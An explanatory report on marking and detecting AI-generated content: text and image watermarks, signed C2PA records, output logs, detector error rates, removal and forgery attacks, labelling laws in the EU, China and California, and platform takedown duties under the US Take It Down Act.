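OpenAI had a text watermark well before it released one. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that the tool had been ready for about a year. When OpenAI announced its current system in October 2026, its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The European Union's AI Act now requires providers to mark generated text, and the three largest Western developers have all begun doing so.

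| Developer | Text that carries a watermark | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool as of September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Output from 19 Claude models, worldwide and by default | Approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, plus some business customers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, in a rollout that began in October 2026, and API customers anywhere who switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

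Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six of its older models may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes certain settings that control how the model picks words.

OpenAI's system, textGrain, combines ideas from the green list and Aaronson's method. A program uses the key to sort the vocabulary into groups and give each group a random score, then shifts probability towards the high-scoring groups. A limit on the shift keeps part of the choice random, so the same prompt can still lead to different answers. Averaged over the possible scores, each token's probability is unchanged.

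OpenAI reports that the detector catches about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1 percent. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that the rates for mathematics were "substantially lower" and that OpenAI gave no percentages for them in its text. OpenAI says textGrain did at least as well as the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text, but it hasn't published that comparison. OpenAI's figures look much better than those of Nemecek and colleagues for SynthID-Text, but the two tests used different models and texts.

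The budget makes textGrain harder to detect in some texts, at least in theory. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, consider a text of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) of the marks survives editing and the chance that the model doesn't pick its most likely token is n^(−q). For long texts, a good enough test can find Aaronson's watermark whenever 2p + q < 1, but can find textGrain in its basic form only when p + q < 1/2.

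In a text of 10,000 tokens with q = 0.4, the model's most likely token has a probability of about 97.5 percent at each step. The limit for Aaronson's scheme is then p = 0.3, so about 6 percent of the marks have to survive. For textGrain it is p = 0.1, or about 40 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, because the theorem ignores constant factors. When the model has plenty of choice and q is 0, the two limits are the same. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also show that keeping some randomness doesn't make textGrain's limit unavoidable, since a different scheme with the same budget can be detectable where textGrain isn't.

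A watermark match doesn't show who wrote a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could put an AI signature on its press releases by having Claude tidy or translate them. This is certainly true of translation, because Claude chooses every word. For proofreading, it depends on how much Claude changes. If it only corrects the commas, nearly every word is still the human author's, which leaves little room for a signal.

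Outsiders also can't easily confirm that a provider is marking its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find Claude's watermark without the key by asking Claude to copy out a number and then pick one of four words, such as the names of fruits. A watermark should bias the choice toward different words after different numbers. In ten initial set-ups, a published version of this test found no watermark in text from Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked.

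A redesigned test showed a clear shift in Fable and none in two Claude models that Anthropic wasn't yet marking. But Fable had refused 44 percent of the requests, more often for some numbers than for others, so the planned analysis was inconclusive. An unmarked open-weight model also showed a shift of the same size. When Anthropic later began marking the two other Claude models, one of them showed a similar shift, so a watermark is the most likely explanation for Fable's. Months of work didn't settle the question, so a regulator who wants to check compliance will need a detector from the provider.

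Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to a person or organisation, but a detector wouldn't be enough to verify this. Nemecek and colleagues note that a provider could secretly give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by checking which key matches. Outsiders would see no difference in the text, so only an audit of how the company assigns its keys could rule this out.

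### Images, audio and video

A picture has millions of pixels, and a program can change each of them slightly without anyone noticing. Suppose it adds or subtracts 1 from the brightness of a million pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255, following a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. A detector that has the pattern multiplies each pixel's brightness by its plus or minus and adds up the results. The mark contributes 1,000,000 to the total. The picture contributes a roughly random amount, because its bright and dark areas are unrelated to the pattern. If brightness typically varies by 50, that amount is about 50 × √1,000,000, or 50,000, so the mark's contribution is 20 times as large. If someone crops away three-quarters of the picture, the mark's contribution is still 10 times as large as the picture's, provided the detector can line up the pattern with what remains.

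*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, which uses neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. After a picture is generated, a network called an encoder makes small changes to it, and a second network, the decoder, checks for them later. The mark doesn't depend on how the picture was generated, so the same encoder works with any image generator, including another company's. Developers generally train such a pair of networks together on images that have been compressed, cropped or recoloured, so that the mark survives ordinary handling.

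The decoder detects whether an image contains a mark and reads a short code inside it, which can distinguish between different generators or customers. Gowal and colleagues treat these tasks separately because a damaged image may still clearly contain a mark when the code is no longer readable. In their published comparison, they set every system to wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 unmarked images, then measured how many marked images it missed after various edits. They report that the version Google offers to partners had the best combination of accuracy and image quality. Because automatic measures of quality are unreliable, they relied mainly on people to judge whether the mark was visible.

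SynthID puts its mark in the frames of a video and in the sound wave of an audio clip. Detection depends on length for audio as it does for text, and OpenAI lists clips that are too short among the reasons its checker may find nothing.

SynthID is spreading quickly. Google had used it to mark over 10 billion images and video frames by October 2025. A year later, gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) put the total at more than 180 billion pieces of content, including partners' output. OpenAI has added SynthID to its images since May 2026 and to supported audio since July.

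On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that it checks pictures, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Previously, people needed a separate tool to check each company's content. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, stresses that finding no mark doesn't show that a person made the file, because many generators don't use SynthID.

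Google bars bulk queries to the detector. One reason to limit queries, according to Gowal and colleagues, is that an attacker with unlimited access could keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark. The same risk may explain why text detectors, whose signal is easier to damage, are still open only to approved users.

### Signed records

Most provenance metadata follows C2PA, an open standard named after the industry group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Companies usually call the records Content Credentials. Camera makers, news organisations and AI companies use them, so a record can support a claim that a photograph is genuine or that a picture is artificial.

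The record is called a manifest. An image generator creates one as follows:

1. It writes down how the file came about, such as which tool produced it and when.
2. It computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the picture and adds it to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key that belongs to the company and attaches a certificate identifying the company.

Anyone can then check the file with free software, which recomputes the hash, confirms that the signature matches the manifest, and checks whether a trusted authority issued the certificate. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new signed manifest that refers to the old one, so the file builds up a history.

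A valid signature proves that whoever holds the company's key vouched for this statement about this exact file. This is stronger evidence than a watermark because it doesn't depend on a statistical threshold, and the signed statement can include details that wouldn't fit in an invisible mark. If someone changes even one pixel with an ordinary program, the picture no longer matches the hash.

However, the signature does not show whether the content is true. If a foreign agent prints a forged government letter and photographs it with a camera that supports C2PA, the manifest will correctly record that a real camera took the picture at a certain time, even though the letter is forged. OpenAI similarly warns that a verified file may be inaccurate or presented in the wrong context.

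The records are also easy to lose. Taking a screenshot creates a new file without the manifest, and many sites drop metadata from uploaded pictures. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company therefore uses both a manifest and a SynthID mark on its images. The manifest gives the details, and the SynthID mark may survive if the manifest is lost. If OpenAI's checker finds neither, it reports no conclusion about where the image came from.

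### Searching a provider's log

A company that runs a hosted model could save a copy of everything the model produces. Anyone with a suspicious text or picture could then ask the company to search for it. This method doesn't alter the output, so quality is unaffected, and it works on predictable text such as computer code, where watermarks are weakest.

An ordinary hash finds only exact copies, so finding close matches requires a different method. A program can convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and look for entries with similar numbers. Images can be matched in much the same way, and platforms already check uploads against known abusive images. In 2023 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested this kind of search on a log of 15 million generated texts. They detected 80 to 97 percent of passages that another program had paraphrased, while wrongly matching 1 percent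 of human-written ones.

False matches become a bigger problem as the log grows. If the chance of a false match between two unrelated items is one in a billion, a search through 10 billion entries will produce about ten false matches. The company can require a closer match, but it will then miss more edited copies. Matches are fairly reliable for long, unusual passages but not for short, common ones.

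A log can also contain more information than a watermark, since the provider may know which account made the request and when. That would help identify the anonymous maker of a faked picture, if they used a hosted service. But logging also means keeping a searchable record of what millions of innocent people asked for, including medical questions and private letters. A company could store the numbers instead of the full text, which would reduce the danger but not remove it.

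A match in a log of a model's outputs doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because a user can paste in someone else's article and ask the model to repeat it. Nobody keeps a central log for open-weight models, which people run on their own machines. Whoever runs such a model can usually also leave out the step that adds a watermark. Christ, Gunn and colleagues have proposed building the watermark into the model's weights, so that the output carries it no matter who runs the model.

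### Guessing without a mark

AI-content detectors are meant for content that carries no mark, record or log entry. Their developers usually train a program on many human and AI examples until it can tell them apart. In text, the clues include phrases and sentence patterns common in AI writing. Anthropic gives the example of the word "quietly", which AI models use more than one might expect. In pictures, the clues may be textures or lighting that cameras rarely produce.

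Early text detectors were inaccurate. OpenAI's, released in January 2023, caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text, and the company withdrew it within six months. Commercial detectors have improved a lot since then. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared several and found that the best, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind on most lengths and types of text. That result applies to 2025 models, and a detector has to be retrained as models change. Gowal and colleagues expect detection to get harder as generated images become more realistic.

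Low average error rates can also hide high ones for particular groups. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of the essays as AI-written, probably because the writers used a smaller range of words. Newer detectors may well do better, but a school or agency should ask for error rates on writers similar to those whose work it will check.

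The share of a detector's alarms that are correct also depends on how common AI content is among the items checked. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 items are AI-made, and a detector catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 95 of the 100 AI-made items and 99 of the 9,900 others, so only about half of its 194 alarms are correct. If half the items were AI-made, about 99 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

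Cutting false alarms helps much more than catching the last few AI-made items. Even if the detector caught all 100 AI-made items, only half of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 1 item in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, about nine alarms in ten would be correct.

The same arithmetic applies to watermarks. If 1 percent of a set of 200-token passages came from OpenAI's marked models, about 45 percent of the alarms from a detector with textGrain's published rates would be correct. At the green list's threshold of 3 false positives in 100,000, more than 99 percent would be correct. A provider can choose a similarly strict threshold for textGrain, but the detector will then miss more short passages, which are already the hardest to catch.

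## Where marking fails, and what labelling laws can achieve

Marking AI pictures can fail in five ways. The company behind the generator may never add a mark, someone may remove the mark, someone may forge one, the platform may not keep or display it, or the viewer may miss, ignore or misunderstand it. A law that deals with one of these failures may do nothing about the others.

### Removal by editing and rewriting

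The green-list example had 130 green tokens out of 200, which gave a z of 4.2. If someone rewrites the text and the green count drops to 115, z falls to 15/√50, or about 2.1. Unmarked text scores that high about one time in 60, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would miss this text. The mark can survive more rewriting in a longer text. With the same 57.5 percent of its tokens green, a text of about 710 tokens would still reach the threshold.

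Light editing leaves more of the watermark intact. *ByteMark* (2026) tested five text watermarks after a program randomly deleted 15 percent of the words or inserted the same share of random tokens. For four of them, including SynthID and the green list, a marked text still scored higher than a human-written one more than 95 percent of the time.

A real detector has to use a fixed threshold, which makes that result less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose marked texts average 130 green tokens out of 200, and someone replaces 15 percent of the tokens at random. Each replacement also changes the green list for the next token, so about 28 percent of the signal is lost and the average falls to about 122. A marked text would still outscore an unmarked one about 99 percent of the time, but only about one marked text in six would reach a threshold of z = 4. Rijo reports a similar weakness in a deployed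 system, OpenAI's textGrain, whose detection rate drops to 17 percent once a quarter of the words have changed.

A program that rewrites the whole text usually does more damage to the mark. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested SemStamp, which marks the meaning of whole sentences and so should survive a change of wording. But rewriting programs often split or merge sentences, and SemStamp uses the previous sentence to check each one, so one split can also spoil the signal in neighbouring sentences. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) and *OpenMarkX* (2025) report heavy losses for their own designs, while *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (2026) reports much smaller ones for a scheme called HammingMark.

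| Test | False positive rate | Marked texts still detected after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SemStamp, tested by Li and colleagues | 5% | 22%, down from 91% |
| *WoE Wrote It?*, on two models | At most 1.1% | 35% and 57% |
| *OpenMarkX*, on 200-token texts | 1% | 32% after one rewrite, 17% after three |
| HammingMark, in *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* | 1% | 82–97%, down from 97–100% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since the models, texts and rewriting programs differ. Most of the figures also come from designers testing their own schemes. HammingMark is a good reason not to treat the lower figures as final, but *CORE-BREW* (2026), which presents a rival scheme, concedes that aggressive enough rewriting can destroy most marks that depend on word choice, including its own.

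### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that better design can't solve this problem completely, provided two assumptions hold. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the content significantly worse. Strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can do two things:

1. **Judge quality.** For any prompt and response, the attacker can tell how good the response is, at least up to the standard of the marked model's own answers.
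2. **Make small random changes.** Each change has a reasonable chance of leaving the response at least as good, and a long enough series of them can lead from one good response to practically any other.

Under these assumptions, an efficient attacker can turn a marked response into one that is at least as good and that, with high probability, the detector no longer flags. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key or even which marking scheme was used.

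In the proof, the attacker moves at random through the set of good responses, rejecting any step that lowers the quality. After enough steps, the current response is unrelated to both the starting point and the secret key, so the detector flags it no more often than it flags innocent content. The new response doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. If the prompt asked for an essay, the attacker can use any essay that would get the same grade.

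*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) calls the theorem "a proven ceiling" on robustness. The proof is sound, but how far the theorem applies depends on its assumptions.

For text, the assumption about judging quality is fairly safe, because grading an answer is usually no harder than writing it, and the attacker can ask the marked model for a grade. The assumption about small changes is less certain. Zhang and colleagues point out that a watermark needs many good responses to choose from, so an answer that can't be varied, such as the only correct answer to a maths problem, can't be watermarked. Many good responses therefore exist wherever marking works, but this doesn't mean that small changes connect them. In a computer program, renaming a variable in one place breaks the code, so the attacker has to rename it everywhere at once. The theorem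 allows changes like that, and better models make them easier, so this obstacle is probably temporary.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on news text from a small open-weight model with three different watermarks. The average z fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green list, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant of it, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a different type of scheme. GPT-4 compared the original and altered texts on a scale from −1 (strongly prefers the original) to +1 (strongly prefers the altered text), and the averages were between −0.07 and −0.09. That suggests little loss of quality, but the scale did not register mild preferences, and the averages covered only successful attacks.

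For images, making small changes is the easier step, because an enormous number of slightly different pictures look equally good. Judging quality was harder in 2023, when general-purpose models couldn't yet grade pictures reliably and attackers had to use cruder automatic measures. Zhang and colleagues expected the models' grading to improve, but even with the cruder measures they removed the marks of two image schemes with only minor damage to the pictures. *MarkNull* (2026) tested Google's SynthID image watermark on 20 AI-generated pictures. The mark withstood one type of attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. Twenty pictures are too few to estimate a precise failure rate, but the test shows that deliberate removal can defeat a commercial system.

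The theorem does not rule out what Zhang and colleagues call weak watermarks, which survive copying and pasting and, depending on the design, edits up to some limit. They can reveal when a student hands in a chatbot's essay unchanged, help developers keep AI text out of their training data, and make large-scale deception harder. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's mark completely but that replacing every word will, though it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but if another program did it, the text is still AI-generated.

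### Secret and public detectors

A public detector lets a journalist check a suspicious file without asking the provider for help. But someone trying to remove a mark can also use it to check whether they have succeeded. In the *OpenMarkX* tests, the detection rate after a single rewrite was 32 percent when the rewriter had no access to the detector and 3 percent when the rewriter had a copy.

A secret detector avoids this, but outsiders then have to trust the provider about which texts carry its mark and how often the detector is wrong. Google's ban on bulk queries is a compromise, though someone who cares about a single picture may need only a few queries.

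Some cryptographic schemes embed a signature that anyone can verify but only the provider can create, which makes forgery much harder. They don't prevent removal, and an attacker can use the public check to find out when the signature is gone.

### Forgery

A forged mark can make genuine work look AI-generated. A student could fail a course because of a forged watermark in an essay they wrote themselves, and a politician could use a forged mark to dismiss a real photograph.

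In 2024 Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev showed that an attacker could learn enough about several leading text watermarks to forge them for under $50. On average, more than 80 percent of their attempts to forge or remove a mark succeeded. Andreas Müller and colleagues later forged one family of image watermarks using a single marked picture as a reference. These experiments suggest that a school or court should want more than a watermark match before punishing anybody, though they used published schemes and don't show that anyone can forge the marks of Google or OpenAI.

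Signed records are harder to forge because the forger needs either the secret key or a flaw in the device that holds it. In September 2025, for example, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that it hadn't taken.

A watermark robust enough to survive editing will also survive edits that change the meaning, so a match doesn't show that the provider's model wrote the particular sentence in dispute.

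### Marks that never existed or never arrived

Many commercial services, as well as people running open-weight models at home, haven't marked their output. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2026), in *Missing the Mark*, studied widely used image generators before the EU's marking duties took effect. The first version of their audit, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), covered 50 systems and found adequate watermarking in 38 percent and adequate deepfake labels in 8 percent. The published version reports the same figure for watermarking but 18 percent for labels.

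In August 2026 the news site Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors for the output of 13 large providers. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other providers' detectors, only one recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

Even when a generator marks its output, the mark may never reach the viewer. Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms in autumn 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test, which used more than 200 files in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

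Marking fails partly because companies record a file's origin in different formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, from a standards body for the news industry, reports that Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta had recorded their origin in an older metadata format instead of Content Credentials. But LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every file from OpenAI's models, so the technology can work when the AI developer and the platform support the same standard.

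Platforms also sometimes read marks without showing them to users. Many read Content Credentials but sometimes use them only internally, Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator. They may do this for commercial reasons. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge has said that engagement drops significantly once people know that something is AI-generated (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

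All these tests were also easy for the platforms. The files came from companies that had promised to mark their output, and the person posting them wasn't hiding anything. Platforms presumably label deceptive content less often.

### What labels do to belief

An AI label describes how content was made, but readers tend to treat it as a judgement of whether the content is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2024 with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

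Labels on some content can also make people trust the rest too much. In 2025 Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU claims paired with real or AI-generated images. Labelling the AI images made the false claims shown with them less believable, as intended, but it also made the true ones less believable. Labelling some images also made false claims shown with real, unlabelled photographs more believable. Putting a misleading caption on a real photograph is an old and easy way to deceive people, and AI labels may make it more effective.

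Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had found the same thing in 2020 with fact-checkers' warnings. People considered sharing about 30 percent of false headlines when none carried warnings. When some did, people considered sharing 16 percent of those with warnings and 36 percent of those without. On these figures, warnings reduce total sharing of false headlines only if they cover more than about 32 percent of them. The comparison with AI labels is loose, because an AI image isn't necessarily misleading and the effect on unlabelled items would probably shrink if labels were rare. But Instagram's 14 percent in the March test is well below 32 percent.

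Some people notice a label, believe it and are influenced by the content anyway. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or be accused of one. Explicit warnings weakened the videos' influence but didn't eliminate it, even among viewers who accepted that the video was fake. This matters for the woman in the faked sexual picture, who will be humiliated even if her colleagues know it is artificial.

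### The liar's dividend

As people learn that AI can fake anything, real evidence becomes easier to deny. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated, although thousands of people had been there.

In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians facing a scandal gained support by calling the story misinformation when people had only read about the scandal. The claim didn't help when people had seen a video. That is fairly encouraging, but the result depends on people trusting video, and they may trust it less as fakes improve.

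AI marks don't help much against such denials, since the absence of a mark doesn't prove that a photograph is real. A detector's mistakes can even give a liar evidence. If it wrongly flags one genuine picture in 1,000 and photographers publish 2,000 pictures of a rally, it will flag about two. A camera that signs its pictures gives an honest photographer more help. Pennycook and colleagues' experiments also support labelling genuine material. When some true headlines carried a "true" label, people no longer gave extra credence to unlabelled false ones.

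### Three labelling laws

The European Union, China and California now require companies to mark AI output. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act both took effect on 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice gives the details of the EU's requirements.

| Failure | EU | China | California |
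|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Code requires two layers of marking for most content | Ban on removing labels or offering tools to do so | Hidden marks must be extremely hard to remove, as far as feasible |
| Forged | Code requires signed metadata | Ban on forging labels | No specific ban |
| Never applied | All providers must mark output | Providers must mark output, and platforms must look for unmarked AI content | Providers with over 1 million monthly users must mark output |
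| Lost in transit | Code tells AI companies to keep existing marks | Platforms must check files and add labels | Large platforms must keep and show records from 2027 |
| Ignored | Professional users must label deepfakes clearly | Visible labels on content that could mislead | Providers must offer a visible label, which users can decline |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. That extension has now ended. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

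Providers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that a machine can detect that they are artificial. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission and its advisers found no single technique that was effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Companies that sign the code therefore generally have to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Under the terms IPTC (2026) quotes, they must also give the public a free way to check content. By 2 February 2027 the signatories need a shared system that directs people to the right detector, so that a fact-checker doesn't have to try each company's tool in turn.

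Signing the code is optional and doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the law. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories for the section on providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Midjourney and xAI, which both run popular image generators, aren't on the list. They still have to mark their output and convince national regulators that their own methods are adequate.

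The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) exempt spelling corrections and translations from marking, but not summaries or substantial rewrites, according to Faegre Drinker. A foreign agent could therefore have an AI translate a forged document without the provider having to mark the translation, although Claude currently marks its translations. Very short texts are another gap. Uuk reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, told Euractiv that the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many social media posts are shorter than that.

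According to the European Commission, professional users must visibly label deepfakes and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The duty doesn't cover private individuals, including the maker of the faked sexual picture. A separate ban on AI systems that make such pictures without consent took effect on 2 December, and it addresses that harm much better than a label would.

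**China.** The Chinese measures cover the most links in the chain. Providers must put visible labels on content that could mislead the public and hidden labels in the metadata of their files. Platforms must then check each upload. They must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated if they find a hidden label, possibly AI-generated if they find none but the user says it is AI-made, and suspected to be AI-generated if they find only other signs of AI. App stores must check whether the AI apps they carry provide the required labels.

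The "suspected" label lets a platform act on unmarked content. But it often depends on AI-content detectors, so some genuine photographs will be labelled too, and a dishonest official could use the label to discredit them. For the hidden label, the measures require only metadata, which a screenshot can remove. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Users can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months, which may help investigators but also reduces users' privacy.

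California's law covers images, video and audio but not text. The hidden mark must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, as far as feasible. Providers must also offer a free public detector, so the seven companies without one in the August audit may have been breaking the law, if Indicator was right that it applied to them. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, which is small for a company like Google.

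Later duties address several gaps in the first ones. From January 2027 large platforms must check files for standard provenance records and show users what they find, and they may not knowingly remove the records. Websites that host AI models may not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required marks. From 2028 makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must let users attach a hidden record to the pictures they take. This is the part of the law most likely to help with the liar's dividend.

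Regulators can check the duties on large companies cheaply. One Indicator journalist made about 200 files, posted them and counted the labels, and a public agency could repeat that every month. This makes labelling much easier to verify than most rules about training data, at least for companies that sell to the public. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that its results showed the companies' voluntary promises "cannot be taken seriously." The share of labelled posts could rise quickly once platforms face penalties, because the companies already have most of the technology. Regulators have no comparable test for a model running on someone's own computer, because they can't see how many files the user makes or whether any carry a mark.

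## Platforms, app stores and other distribution channels

A regulator can't see what someone makes on a home computer, but a picture usually has to be shared before it does its worst harm. Someone who fakes a sexual picture of a woman needs a website or messaging service to send it to her colleagues. A social network can see the picture, the account that posted it, the comments and any complaint from the woman. A model developer sees at most the request, and a chipmaker sees nothing. A few firms carry most online traffic, so a rule for a dozen companies can cover much of what people look at.

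American free-speech law also pushes regulators toward regulating distribution. In August 2026, a federal appeals panel found that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse images at home if they show no real child (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The defendant still faces charges for producing and distributing such images.

Distribution channels include companies that do quite different jobs. Social networks, search engines and messaging services carry content. App stores, web hosts and payment firms keep tools available, including some made only to create fake nudes. DNA manufacturers and online marketplaces sell the physical things someone might need to carry out a harmful plan, whether or not a model helped write it.

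### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act creates crimes for publishing intimate images and separately requires platforms to remove them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publication causes harm or the publisher intends it to. A forgery counts only if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from a real picture. There are exceptions for matters of public concern and for anything the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the person shown is a minor. Similar offences cover real intimate images, and threatening to publish either kind is also a crime. The Act does not make it a crime merely to create a forgery.

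The removal duty works as follows:

1. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request. It identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that the person did not consent.
2. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at the latest.
3. In the same period, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

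The duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host material from users, plus sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It doesn't cover email or broadband providers. The FTC enforces it, and the Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores them. The Act's definition of an intimate image, taken from an earlier statute, covers nudity and sexual acts. It would usually exclude a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini, even if she found it humiliating.

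Platforms had a year to prepare before the FTC (2026) began enforcement on 19 May 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The week before, the agency sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited complaints in September. By early December, however, the agency did not appear to have sued any platform over the takedown duty, so there is little public evidence of how well platforms comply.

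Prosecutors have achieved more. James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, was sentenced to 15 years in prison in September 2026. He had harassed several women with real and AI-generated images and posted more than 700 images to a site for child abuse material. Most of the sentence is presumably for his other crimes, which included cyberstalking, since the Act's maximum is two or three years per offence.

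An earlier experiment suggests that legal duties change how platforms respond. In 2024 Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. They reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day and none of the others within three weeks. American copyright law already gave platforms a strong reason to act on complaints, but no such law backed X's nudity rule. The FTC could use the same method to audit compliance with the new duty.

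### How a platform recognises a picture

Ordinary hashes find only exact copies, so platforms look for near-copies with a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. One of the simplest versions works like this:

1. A program shrinks the picture to 9 pixels wide and 8 high and removes the colour.
2. It compares each pixel with its neighbour to the right and writes a 1 if the pixel is brighter and a 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 digits.
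3. It compares those digits with the stored hashes of pictures that people have already reported, and counts the positions where they differ.
4. If 10 or fewer differ, it treats the picture as a match and blocks it or sends it to a reviewer.

Saving a picture at lower quality or brightening it changes few digits, because a light patch is still lighter than the dark patch beside it. Mirroring the picture or cropping it heavily can change many digits.

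Two unrelated pictures would typically differ in about 32 of the 64 digits. If the digits were random, two pictures would differ in 10 or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. But false matches become more common as the list of hashes grows, and a platform storing a million hashes would wrongly flag about one innocent upload in 100. Real systems use longer hashes for this reason. Meta's PDQ has 256 digits, which makes accidental matches extremely rare, though pictures that look alike can still cause false matches.

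Hash matching doesn't work on a new fake, because there is no stored hash to compare it with. Running an image generator again with the same request produces a different pose or background, and so a different hash. The woman pictured has to find and report each new image, and she may never see those shared in a private group. A classifier can recognise nudity in images it hasn't seen before, but it can't determine whether the person pictured consented.

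Companies can share hashes without sharing the pictures. With StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, a victim computes the hash on her own phone and sends only the hash to participating platforms, which can then block the picture even if nobody has posted it yet. The Take It Down Act requires much less. Its duty to remove copies covers "identical" ones, so a company could argue that a cropped copy doesn't count, and the Act has no explicit duty to look for copies uploaded later.

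Encrypted messaging is a bigger gap. In apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so the company can't use hashes to find pictures and remove them. The Act still doesn't exempt these services, and the FTC lists messaging apps among those the Act covers. The company can act when a recipient reports a message, if the app then sends the company a readable copy.

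In 2021 Apple planned to check photos on people's phones for known child abuse images before they were uploaded to its cloud storage. Security researchers objected that governments could demand that Apple add other pictures to the list of images to check for. Within weeks, programmers had also produced unrelated pictures with the same hash, the code Apple's system used to match images. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

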